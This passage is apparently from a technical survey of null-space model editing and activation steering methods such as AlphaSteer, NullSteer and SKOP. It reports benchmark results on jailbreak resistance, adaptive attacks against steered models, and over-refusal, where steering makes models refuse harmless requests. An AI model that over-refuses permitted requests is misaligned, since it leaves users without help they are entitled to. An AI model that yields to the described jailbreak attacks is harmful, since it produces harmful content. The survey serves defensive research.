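Specificity on Llama3-8B still fell by about 20 points, although in theory the edits leave preserved knowledge untouched. This is probably because the guarantee covers only K₀, and the keys of related subjects partly overlap with the edited key. In the two-coordinate example, the change (0, 5) would add 2 to the value of a related fact with the key (2, 0.4), doubling it. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset that tests specificity with less closely related questions, the score stayed at about 32 to 33%.

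An edited model's text can also contain errors that these scores don't measure. After the Lower Assam edit, a GPT2-XL model edited with MEMIT produced rambling text about seas and the Mediterranean. The AlphaEdit version produced readable travel advice about Romania, but named Bari, an Italian city, as the capital.

### Newer models

Suresh and Hariharan also tried five models not covered in the original study. AlphaEdit worked best on Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy was 99.8% and specificity fell from 84% to 80%. Efficacy was also high on Llama3.2-3B (97.5%) and Llama3.2-1B (91.7%), but specificity fell by 21 and 25 points respectively.

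AlphaEdit's efficacy was only 45% on Google's Gemma2-2B and 49% on Microsoft's Phi3-3.8B, no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan point out that Gemma2 rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas AlphaEdit assumes the output is added unchanged. This could explain why the edits failed to store the new facts. It explains damage to preserved facts less well, because if the output Wk for a preserved fact is unchanged, its rescaled version is too.

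The Phi3 result is harder to interpret because, even before editing, the model assigned Berlin a slightly higher probability than Paris as the capital of France, so the test could barely measure its knowledge. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the way Phi3 combines several weight matrices interferes with locating facts, but they have not checked this inside the model.

### More edits, general tasks and refusals

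Fang and colleagues found no loss on six language-understanding tasks after 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits and added further tests, including BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. The scores below are for Llama3-8B, and a perfect score is 1.

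| Edits | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

General ability largely held up through 3,000 edits and collapsed after about 5,000. The XSTest score of 0.33 is what a model would get by treating every request alike, if the test has equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests and the score averages over the two kinds. So the edited model had probably stopped telling them apart, but we can't tell from the score whether it refused everything or nothing. Three other models also ended at 0.33, but they had started at only about 0.4, which left little room for a decline to show.

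The smaller Llama3.2-3B lost its general abilities much sooner. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 within the first 1,000 edits, yet its efficacy on CounterFact was still 97.5% after 2,000. A model can therefore score well on the edited facts even when editing has severely damaged its other abilities.

On CounterFact, efficacy after 5,000 edits was 48 to 49% in all four models tested, including Llama3-8B, which was still doing reasonably well on general tasks. After 10,000 edits, it was back up to 69% in Llama3-8B and 98% in GPT-J. This recovery is hard to explain because the edits accumulate, and Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether it is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The general-task results are better evidence for a limit near 5,000 edits.

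They also couldn't reproduce the original scores for generated text. The fluency measure penalises repetition, and the consistency measure compares the model's writing with a Wikipedia article about the new answer. For the edited Llama3-8B, fluency was 569 instead of the published 622, and consistency was 3.4 instead of 32.4. The unedited model also scored far below its published figures, which suggests a fault in the evaluation. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to a text-generation function that may mishandle longer prompts when it processes them in batches. Replacing it appeared to fix the unedited model's output, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. It is still unclear whether this is due to another bug or real damage from editing. The efficacy and specificity scores can't be used to find out, because they compare the probabilities of two given answers and don't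 require the model to write anything.

### Why the null space leaks

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, attribute the damage from long runs of edits partly to the null space itself. K₀K₀ᵀ is usually full rank, so all its eigenvalues are positive and its true null space contains only the zero vector. With an exact projector, AlphaEdit couldn't make any edits. In practice it treats small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.01, while Liu and colleagues cite 0.02. With either cutoff, PK₀ is not quite zero, so each edit slightly changes the preserved values.

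A three-coordinate example shows how these changes build up. Let W = (1, 0, 0), and suppose the four preserved keys are (2, ±0.02, ±0.02), with every combination of signs. Each has the value 2. K₀K₀ᵀ then has the eigenvalues 16, 0.0016 and 0.0016. The last two are below the cutoff, so P keeps the second and third coordinates. The first edit raises the value of the key (2, 1, 0) by 5, using the change (0, 5, 0). The second does the same for the key (2, 0, 1), using (0, 0, 5). (The example ignores the size penalty.)

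| Preserved key | Original value | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.02, 0.02) | 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| (2, 0.02, −0.02) | 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| (2, −0.02, 0.02) | 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| (2, −0.02, −0.02) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Liu and colleagues measure leakage as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, the square root of the summed squared errors, where V₀ holds the original values and Δ is the total change so far. The leakage is 0.2 after one edit and 0.28 after two. Some errors cancel, but the first key's value changes by another 0.1 with each edit. After ten such edits with more coordinates, a key whose small components were all positive would have a value of 3 instead of 2.

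The example also shows that leakage can be much larger than a small eigenvalue suggests. The leakage from one edit equals the size of the change times the square root of the eigenvalue, here 5 × √0.0016 = 0.2. With an eigenvalue cutoff of 0.02, a change of the same size could leak as much as 0.7.

When Liu and colleagues measured leakage over 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. This makes sense because MEMIT penalises any disturbance to preserved keys, even a small one, whereas AlphaEdit drops that penalty on the assumption that P has removed the disturbance.

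Combining edits can cause a different kind of leakage, even if P is exact. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) consider organisations that each edit a copy of the same model and then merge their changes. An existing merging method multiplies each change ΔP by a matrix M. A preserved key then passes through M before it reaches P, and M can turn it into a vector that P doesn't remove. When ten parties made 500 edits each to GPT-2 XL, up to 14% of the merged change, measured by size, fell outside the null space. Edit success was 80%, compared with 97% when all the edits were made in one place, and specificity was 4 points lower. Plain averaging would avoid this leakage, because it only multiplies each change by a number, which doesn't alter the change's null space. Sugawara and Okada instead derive merging weights that account for P, which largely restored both scores.

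### BetaEdit's remedy

BetaEdit makes three changes to AlphaEdit. It restores the penalty on disturbing K₀, so that the method accounts for any disturbance P doesn't prevent. It adds the keys of past edits to the knowledge that P protects. It also recomputes P about every 1,000 edits, because doing so after every edit would be too slow.

Liu and colleagues tested this with edits made one at a time. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable of all possible answers, so their percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, BetaEdit's efficacy was 73%, while AlphaEdit's and MEMIT's had fallen to zero. The model edited with BetaEdit scored 57% on MMLU, compared with 10% for models that had collapsed. On ZsRE, BetaEdit reached 97% and MEMIT 93%, while AlphaEdit was again at zero. AlphaEdit did much better on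 GPT-J, with 83% on CounterFact against BetaEdit's 86%.

BetaEdit preserved general ability much better than it preserved related facts. By the stricter measure, specificity on CounterFact fell from 22% to 10% in Llama3-8B and from 14% to 4% in Qwen3-4B.

Protecting past edits also helped general ability. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, efficacy was 96% and the MMLU score 60% with this protection, but 0% and 10% without it. Liu and colleagues explain this with a theorem showing that protecting earlier edits makes the total change to the weights smaller, provided successive edits don't work against one another. In their main comparison, MEMIT always includes a penalty for disturbing past edits. With it, MEMIT still had an efficacy of 87% on Llama3-8B after 5,000 CounterFact edits, by which point AlphaEdit had collapsed.

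In tests of BetaEdit on Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing either the restored penalty or the projection for past edits reduced CounterFact efficacy to zero within 5,000 edits. The model collapsed at very low penalty strengths and resisted new facts at the highest one.

The method works best when each edit concerns a different subject, as in these datasets, because edits that share a key interfere with one another. Liu and colleagues attached edits to the last word of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". Even with past edits protected, efficacy on Llama3-8B was only 55% after 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000 edits.

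### How much the projection contributes

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, question whether AlphaEdit's projection has much effect. In Llama-3-8B, only a few dozen eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ exceed the default cutoff, so the projection matrix P is almost the identity and removes very little. When they switched the projection off and kept the size penalty, the scores for efficacy, generalisation and specificity barely changed over most of the range of penalty strengths. Varying the penalty strength changed the scores substantially.

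In their results for 1,000 edits, a plain size penalty without projection gave 99.9% efficacy and 72.2% specificity, while AlphaEdit gave 99.8% and 73.3%. FisherEdit, which penalises changes more heavily in weights that the model's predictions are sensitive to, raised specificity to 75.7%.

Lowering the cutoff makes P protect more directions. Yang and colleagues found that this improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation, because new facts need some of the same directions. There is also no obvious eigenvalue at which to set the cutoff. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* shows that the spectrum for Llama3-8B falls steeply and then has a long tail of small values.

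These findings are compatible with BetaEdit's. Over 1,000 edits, a projection computed once from general knowledge seems to add little to a well-chosen size penalty. Over 5,000 or more, the models in BetaEdit's tests, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, kept working only when the projection also covered past edits and was combined with the penalty on any interference it didn't remove.

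## AlphaSteer: adding refusal without affecting ordinary prompts

AlphaSteer uses AlphaEdit's projection to change a model's activations instead of its weights. It aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, including those with a jailbreak attached, without altering its answers to ordinary prompts. Adding the same refusal vector to every prompt makes the model refuse harmful requests but also worsens its answers to ordinary prompts. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average usefulness score from 67.1 to 29.1.

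### What a uniform refusal vector damages

Sheng and colleagues made the same comparison on two other models. The usefulness score is the average of four tests. The first measures how many of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process, the model tries to answer. The second is AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares answers to general instructions and an unsteered model scores 50. The other two use 100 problems from GSM8K and 100 from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

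| | XSTest | AlpacaEval | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 92.4 | 50.0 | 45 | 81 |
| with the vector on every prompt | 4.0 | 10.4 | 37 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 97.2 | 50.0 | 67 | 96 |
| with the vector on every prompt | 71.6 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unsteered | 82.0 | 50.0 | 44 | 79 |
| with the vector on every prompt | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Llama refused nearly all the XSTest questions but could still do most of the mathematics. Qwen still tried to answer 72% of the XSTest questions but solved almost no mathematics problems. XSTest counts even a poor attempt as an answer, so testing only for over-refusal would have missed most of the damage to Qwen.

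A refusal vector does less harm at lower strengths. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), refusal steering at a moderate strength lowered the XSTest score by about 10 points. The uniform vector in the table is therefore an extreme case, and outperforming it is only a first test for a selective method.

### Deriving the steering matrix

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed change λr, where r is the refusal vector, with one that depends on the activation:

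h′ = h + λΔh

Each steered layer has its own matrix Δ, chosen so that Δh should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to r for harmful ones.

To meet the first requirement, AlphaSteer computes AlphaEdit's projector P from the activations of a large sample of harmless prompts. With these activations as the columns of H₀, PH₀ is close to zero. If Δ has the form BP, then ΔH₀ = BPH₀ is also close to zero for any B, apart from some leakage because the null space is approximate.

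The second requirement determines B. Let the columns of H₁ be the activations of harmful prompts, and let R be a matrix of the same size with r in every column. Sheng and colleagues choose the B that minimises

‖BPH₁ − R‖² + α‖BP‖²

The first term is the error in reproducing r. The second keeps the matrix small, to avoid overfitting, and α sets its weight. The solution is

Δ = RH₁ᵀP(PH₁H₁ᵀP + αP)⁺

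This is AlphaEdit's formula without the term for past edits. In AlphaEdit, each column of R held the change needed for a different fact, but here all the columns are the same, so Δ is much simpler than it looks.

### A fixed direction and a variable amount

A matrix whose columns all equal r can be written as r1ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. Substituting this into the formula gives

Δ = rwᵀ, where w = (PH₁H₁ᵀP + αP)⁺PH₁1

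A matrix of this form has rank one, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single line. Multiplying it by an activation gives

Δh = (w·h)r

So AlphaSteer always adds a multiple of the same vector, r. The multiplier is λ times the score w·h, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The regression fits w so that harmful prompts score close to 1, and the projection makes harmless calibration prompts score close to 0. In effect, AlphaSteer combines an ordinary refusal vector with a linear detector of harmful prompts.

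The plots in the paper fit this description, although Sheng and colleagues don't present the method this way. As steering strength increases, the activations of harmful prompts move in a single direction while those of harmless prompts barely move. The rank-one form would also take less memory and computation. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so Δ has about 16.8 million entries per layer, while r and w together have only 8,192.

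AlphaSteer applies no threshold to the score, so it never makes a yes-or-no decision about a prompt. The score is also unbounded, so a prompt can score above 1 and receive more than the intended change. It can also score below 0, in which case AlphaSteer subtracts r and makes refusal less likely.

Suppose, for example, that activations have three coordinates and the harmless calibration prompts span the first two axes. P then sets the first two coordinates to zero and keeps the third. One harmful prompt has the activation (1, 1, 2), which P turns into (0, 0, 2). With α close to zero, w = (0, 0, ½), because this gives the harmful prompt a score of 1.

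| Prompt | Activation | Score | Change at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in the calibration set | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | none |
| Harmful | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | r |
| Harmless, not in the calibration set | (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | ¼r |
| Unlike either set | (1, 1, −1) | −0.5 | −½r |

The third prompt, the unseen harmless one, receives a quarter of r because its activation lies slightly outside the plane that the calibration prompts span. A larger α would not help, because it would lower this prompt's score and the harmful prompt's score by the same factor. With α = 1, for example, w becomes (0, 0, 0.4), and the scores fall to 0.2 and 0.8. Changing the steering strength would not help either, because it scales the changes to both activations equally. Adding the unseen prompt to the calibration set would protect it, but in this example the set would then span all three axes and leave no direction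 in which to detect harmful prompts.

Adding a quarter of r may not matter in practice, because refusal rises abruptly with strength. On one published test set, Llama refused nothing at a strength of 0.4, 18% of requests at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5. A harmless prompt with a low score may therefore stay well below the level at which the model starts to refuse. For the same reason, the model can still answer a harmful prompt whose score is slightly too low.

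### Results on three models

Sheng and colleagues calculated r from 720 harmful prompts. They took the average activation for the prompts the model refused and subtracted the average for those it answered. All of these prompts were harmful, so r should reflect the decision to refuse more than the topic of the request. They fitted w to 2,000 harmful prompts. The harmless calibration set consisted of 10,000 general instructions, 4,000 prompts from a dataset on when models should decline, and 900 mathematics problems.

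The test applied seven published sets of jailbreaks to 100 harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged whether the model refused. The table shows the average refusal rate as a percentage and the usefulness score.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks refused, unsteered | 49 | 21 | 25 |
| Jailbreaks refused, vector on every prompt | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Jailbreaks refused, AlphaSteer | 92 | 97 | 98 |
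| Usefulness, unsteered | 67.1 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| Usefulness, vector on every prompt | 29.1 | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Usefulness, AlphaSteer | 67.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the uniform vector's protection and lost at most 1.7 points of usefulness. Changes this small could be due to chance, since each mathematics score comes from only 100 problems and has a margin of error of several points. The weakest result was on one of the seven jailbreak sets, where Llama refused only 63% of the prompts.

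None of the alternatives did as well on both measures. Training Llama to refuse, using the same amount of data, raised its refusal rate to 69% but lowered usefulness to 56.9. It took 20 minutes, compared with 90 seconds for AlphaSteer. A method that steers only when a prompt crosses a threshold reached a refusal rate of 81% but scored zero on both mathematics tests. Sheng and colleagues also tried replacing the linear regression with a small neural network. The model then refused slightly more jailbreaks (93%), but usefulness fell to 56.1 and it answered only 64% of the harmless XSTest questions. They suspect the network overfitted.

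The test questions and jailbreak types did not appear in the training data, so the method had to recognise new kinds of attack. The training and test data were not completely separate, though, because 420 training prompts came from the same collection as the test questions and another 1,000 came from a different collection of jailbreaks.

The refusal rates also depend on the judge. GPT-4o counted an attack as successful unless the model explicitly refused. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that looks for harmful content, rated 71% of the same answers as safe for the unsteered Llama and 99% with AlphaSteer. On one test set, the unsteered model's refusal rate was 0% according to GPT-4o, but Llama-Guard rated 100% of its answers as safe. Sheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a flaw in Llama-Guard, which passes answers that go along with a request without containing anything obviously harmful.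 But such answers may do little harm, so the unsteered model was probably less vulnerable than its refusal rate of 49% suggests.

In a harder test, an attacker had full access to the steered Llama and optimised against it for 200 steps. The model refused 95.5% of the resulting prompts, compared with 79.5% with the uniform vector and 57.5% without steering. Sheng and colleagues attribute the higher refusal rate to the more complex geometry of a steering vector that changes with the prompt. This explanation is doubtful because the rank-one form lets only the vector's size and sign change. The test used only one attack method, so it doesn't show how well the defence would work against others.

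### How many directions to protect

By default, AlphaSteer treats the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, which protects 1,638 of Llama's 4,096 directions and leaves the other 2,458 for detecting harmful prompts. Raising this percentage protects fewer directions.

| Share treated as zero | Directions protected | Jailbreaks refused (%) | XSTest | GSM8K | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
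| 10% | 3,686 | 82 | 92.8 | 81 | 67.4 |
| 30% | 2,867 | 92 | 92.4 | 80 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 1,638 | 92 | 91.2 | 84 | 67.3 |
| 90% | 410 | 98 | 88.4 | 78 | 63.4 |
| 99% | 41 | 99 | 78.0 | 33 | 42.1 |

Results hardly change between 30% and 60%, so the cutoff doesn't need to be exact. At 99%, the model refuses almost everything it would refuse with the uniform vector and loses much of its usefulness.

The projection therefore matters more in AlphaSteer than it seemed to in AlphaEdit, where removing it made little difference over 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit's default cutoff protected only a few dozen directions in Llama, about as many as in the bottom row of this table. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because AlphaEdit protects the inputs to a weight matrix and AlphaSteer protects the residual stream. But the table suggests that a projection needs to cover hundreds of directions before it preserves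 much.

Sheng and colleagues chose the share and the layers by plotting the length of Δh for harmless and harmful prompts and looking for settings that separated the two. Since Δh is the score times r, these plots show how well the score's absolute value distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The separation improved in deeper layers and as the share rose. But usefulness fell at the highest shares, so a researcher who relied on the plots alone could choose too high a share.

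### What the calibration prompts cover

The guarantee extends to a new prompt only as far as its activation lies within the protected directions. Sheng and colleagues measure this as the share of the activation's squared length that those directions contain. For harmless test prompts in Llama, the average share was between 0.959 and 0.993, depending on the layer. At 0.959, 4.1% of the squared length lies outside the protected directions, so the component outside them is about 20% as long as the activation. How much that component matters depends on how closely it lines up with w.

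Coverage depends heavily on the number of calibration prompts. With 3,000 prompts instead of the full set, Llama's usefulness dropped from 67.3 to 52.9, and it answered 58% of the harmless XSTest questions instead of 91%. With 1,000 prompts, usefulness fell further, while the refusal rate on jailbreaks rose to 99.7%. A sample of 1,000 prompts can span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so most harmless prompts have a sizeable component outside that span, and the method starts to behave like the uniform vector.

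The subject of the calibration prompts mattered less. When Sheng and colleagues removed all the mathematics from the calibration set, coverage of mathematics problems fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Llama's GSM8K score stayed at 84 and Gemma's fell from 79 to 78. Qwen's fell from 95 to 91, which could be chance because the test had only 100 problems. General instructions seem to use most of the same directions as school mathematics.

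The calibration uses only the activation at the last token of each prompt. Steering applied while the model writes its reply therefore acts on activations that the sample doesn't include, and P doesn't guarantee that they score near zero. Adding more prompts wouldn't fix this. The good mathematics scores suggest that it did little damage to worked solutions of ordinary length, but long reasoning could be different. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works on large reasoning models, and they tested only models of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

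### Tests by other researchers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who have a competing method, ran the most extensive outside test of AlphaSteer in *LLM-VA*, using 12 models of up to about 15 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results as percentages. The harmless requests come from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and the harmful ones from AdvBench, without jailbreaks.

| | Harmless refused, unsteered | Harmless refused, AlphaSteer | Harmless refused, uniform vector | Harmful answered, unsteered | Harmful answered, AlphaSteer |
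|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 61.9 | 85.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6 | 34.5 | 61.0 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.5 | 88.9 | 94.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4 | 22.1 | 66.5 | 1.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.3 | 20.1 | 72.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

AlphaSteer caused fewer unnecessary refusals than the uniform vector in all five models. The gap was only about 5 points in Gemma-2-9B but more than 20 in each of the others. AlphaSteer also kept 94.5% of the models' scores on six general tests, compared with 89.7% for the uniform vector. Both results support the basic idea of selective steering. But unnecessary refusals still rose by 8 to 14 points in the three models that Sheng and colleagues had also used, an increase their own tests had not shown.

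Part of this increase may come from how OR-Bench labels its requests. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which nearly half of its supposedly harmless requests counted as harmful under other criteria. This can't fully explain the increase for Llama, because its refusals of harmless XSTest questions also rose, from 17% to 27%. In the original study, Llama's XSTest refusals rose only from 7.6% to 8.8%. The two studies used different judges, and Zhang and colleagues ran each test once, so it isn't clear which increase is more typical.

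The result for Qwen3-4B is more worrying. Steering meant to strengthen refusal made the model answer a third of harmful requests, and it refused fewer harmless ones too. A negative score would have this effect, because the method would then subtract r, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the scores. The original study gave no settings for Qwen3, so they had to borrow settings from similar models, and better tuning might have avoided the problem.

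AlphaSteer steers along a fixed direction, with a strength set by a score that differs between prompts. Zhang and colleagues argue that it can't escape the trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and avoiding over-refusal, because changing only the strength of a fixed direction affects harmful and harmless prompts alike. This objection applies fully only to a vector added at the same strength for every prompt. How well AlphaSteer escapes the trade-off depends on how reliably its score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

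In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) built their own version of AlphaSteer to reduce toxic language in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They calibrated it on activations averaged over all the tokens in a text, which they found more robust. For the same reduction in toxicity, the models lost more general ability with AlphaSteer than with the method the paper proposes, especially Qwen2.5-7B.

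They blame overfitting, because the number of entries in Δ grows with the square of the activation's length. But if the target is a single vector, the rank-one form only requires fitting w, which has one weight per coordinate. Their method also fits one weight per coordinate, but it first reduces the activations to their main directions of variation, and it then converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, so the score can't be negative. These two steps seem a more likely reason for its advantage.

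*TERM* (2026), another defence against jailbreaks, reports over-refusal rates for AlphaSteer of 8.8%, 4.4% and 20.8% on the three original models. These match the original XSTest results exactly, so they were probably copied rather than measured again.

### NullSteer: the same idea for images

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to models that take images as well as text. An attacker can make such a model comply with harmful requests by altering an image in ways people may not notice. The paper's method, NullSteer, calculates P from harmless image-text pairs and fits the steering matrix to activations from altered images.

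In NullSteer, the columns of R differ because each is the model's activation when it refuses a different request about the same image. The steering matrix therefore generally has a rank above one, so both the direction and the size of the change can vary with the prompt.

NullSteer also adds a term, β‖BPH₁ − V‖², where V records how each harmful activation differs from its value when the most influential parts of the image are hidden. Zhu and colleagues describe this term as suppressing harmful directions. But as printed, the term is smallest when the added change equals V, so minimising it would push activations towards those directions. The main results depend little on this term. Without it, jailbreaks on one model, MiniGPT-4, succeeded 8.4% of the time instead of 7.3%.

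The tests covered three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The table gives results for the strongest attack, which could change the image by any amount. ASTRA is an earlier steering method without a null-space constraint, and MM-Vet is a general test of image understanding.

| | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, undefended (%) | 53.6 | 76.4 | 53.6 |
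| Jailbreaks that succeeded, ASTRA (%) | 9.1 | 15.5 | 12.4 |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, NullSteer (%) | 7.3 | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| MM-Vet, undefended | 19.4 | 49.1 | 32.6 |
| MM-Vet, ASTRA | 20.6 | 48.7 | 30.6 |
| MM-Vet, NullSteer | 21.1 | 49.0 | 31.2 |

NullSteer prevented most of the jailbreaks and left MM-Vet scores within two points of the undefended models'. XSTest scores changed by less than one point. But ASTRA achieved nearly the same results, so this is only weak evidence that the null space itself helps. Against an attacker who knew the defence and optimised against it, NullSteer reduced the success rate on MiniGPT-4 from 49.1% to 19.3%. That test limited how far the image could change. Zhu and colleagues reported all these figures themselves.

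They also report that usefulness stopped improving once the calibration set had about eight harmless samples. Eight activations can span at most eight of the thousands of directions in these models, whereas AlphaSteer lost much of its usefulness even with 1,000 prompts. Eight samples may be enough because altered images produce activations so unlike ordinary ones that the regression can separate the two with little help from the projection. If so, NullSteer might protect ordinary prompts less well when harmful requests come with unaltered images.

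## SKOP: protecting attention while steering

AlphaSteer is meant to act only on harmful prompts, so its approach doesn't help when the target behaviour should appear on every prompt, for example when a model should adopt a certain attitude and still get its arithmetic right. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, May 2026) introduced SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections) for this case. SKOP applies steering on every prompt but limits how far it shifts the model's attention. It is a form of readout protection, in which the protected measurement is how much attention certain tokens receive.

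### Queries, keys and values

Each attention head (Llama-3.1-8B has 32 per layer) turns every token's activation into three shorter vectors. The query represents what information would be useful at that point in the text, the key represents what kind of information the token offers, and the value is the information itself. These keys and values differ from the ones AlphaEdit uses, which belong to the feed-forward part.

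To process a token, a head compares its query q with the key of each token so far, including its own. The score for token j is

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d′

where d′ is the number of coordinates in a key, 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by attention.

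In *DISCO* (2025), Torop, Masoomi and colleagues steer a model by adding a vector r to its queries. With q + λr in place of q, the score for token j changes by

λ r·kⱼ / √d′

If this change were the same for every token, the attention weights would stay the same, because the softmax would multiply every term by the same factor and then divide it out. Only differences between keys matter. For any two tokens a and b, steering multiplies the ratio of their attention weights by

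exp(λ r·(kₐ − k_b) / √d′)

For the same reason, adding one vector to all the keys has no effect on attention. (These formulas leave out rotary position encoding, a step that rotates queries and keys according to their place in the text. If r is added before the rotation, its effect on a token also depends on how far back the token is.)

Within a head, query steering can only redistribute attention over what the text already contains. This may be why it worked well on multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is in the prompt. Torop and colleagues used it to raise Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a two-option version of TruthfulQA from 72.0% to 84.4%. When the model had to write its own answers, 65.8% were both true and informative with query steering, compared with 83.1% with value steering.

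### How steering can hide the answer

Suppose a model is working out the tip on a $15 pizza, and one head can attend to the tokens "15", "tip" and "the". Keys have two coordinates, the query is (1, 0.5), and the steering vector is (−2, −0.5) at a strength of 1. The example leaves out the division by √d′.

| Token | Key | Score before | Attention before | Score after | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
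| 15 | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 69% | −2 | 11% |
| tip | (2, −1) | 1.5 | 25% | −2 | 11% |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 6% | 0 | 79% |

Steering lowers the first score by 4.5 and the second by 3.5, and leaves the third unchanged. The price is still in the text, but the attention head now takes most of its information from the word "the".

Luo and colleagues found errors of this kind when they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards power-seeking and gave it 100 problems from GSM8K. One problem stated that a pizza delivery cost $15 and asked for the total with a tip. The steered model replied that it couldn't work this out because the cost of the pizza was not provided. In 11% of its answers, it wrongly claimed that information was missing, which the unsteered model never did. Its accuracy was 53%, compared with 75% without steering.

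They trace such errors to a small group of tokens. For each head, they define the focus set as the fewest tokens that together receive 80% of the attention, and call the remaining tokens the tail. In texts averaging about 250 tokens, the focus set contained fewer than 30 tokens, and usually no more than about 15. It stayed small as texts grew from about 100 to 360 tokens.

Attention moved from the focus set to the tail more often as steering got stronger. At a strength of 4, the focus set lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases and at least 25 points in 10%, counting each head at each generation step as one case. Accuracy also fell as strength increased, but this alone doesn't show that the loss of attention caused the errors, because stronger steering could have caused both separately.

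### Why full protection removes the steering

Keeping every attention weight unchanged would also remove the steering effect, because query steering affects the model only through attention. A steering vector that changes no weights must be at right angles to all differences between keys. In the example, it would have to satisfy r·(2, 1) = 0 and r·(2, −1) = 0, which only the zero vector does. In a real head, some nonzero vectors might also qualify, but they would have no effect on the model.

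Luo and colleagues tested an approximate version, adapting AlphaSteer's projection to remove the directions along which keys vary most from the steering vector, so that steering could still use the rest. Removing directions that held only 20% of the variation in keys let the model's other abilities recover but eliminated most of the improvement on TruthfulQA.

When the target behaviour and the protected behaviour depend on the same directions, a projection that fully protects one also removes the other, just as a robot arm can't hold its hand still for one task while moving it for another. A larger calibration set or a more accurate projector wouldn't help, because the overlap is in the model itself. A steering method can either permit some disturbance, for instance by penalising it, or protect something narrower, as SKOP does.

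### Protecting the boundary between focus and tail

SKOP limits movement of attention from the focus set to the tail, but lets attention move freely within each group. The calculation for each head has four steps:

1. Run the unsteered model on a calibration set and record which tokens are in the focus set and which are in the tail.
2. Subtract tail keys from focus keys, and average the products ΔkΔkᵀ of these differences with their own transposes to obtain a matrix Σ.
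3. Find the eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues, taking just enough of them to account for 90% of the total.
4. Remove the part of the steering vector that lies along those eigenvectors.

In the three-token example, "15" and "tip" form the focus set and "the" is the tail. The differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), so Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Removing only the first direction, which accounts for 80% of the total, turns the steering vector (−2, −0.5) into (0, −0.5).

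| Token | Unsteered | Steered | Steered with SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 11% | 47% |
| tip | 25% | 11% | 47% |
| the | 6% | 79% | 6% |

The focus set keeps 94% of the attention, but the steering still has an effect because it moves attention within the set, from "15" to "tip". Luo and colleagues suspect that SKOP steers mostly through such shifts, though they haven't tested this directly. A weakness, also visible in the example, is that SKOP protects only the focus set's total attention, so the token that holds the answer can still lose attention to another token in the set.

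Most heads need no correction, so SKOP projects the steering vector only in the 20% of heads with the highest risk scores, about 205 of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. The other heads receive the original vector. A head's risk score, rᵀΣr / ‖r‖², measures how strongly the steering vector changes the score gaps between focus and tail tokens, relative to the vector's length.

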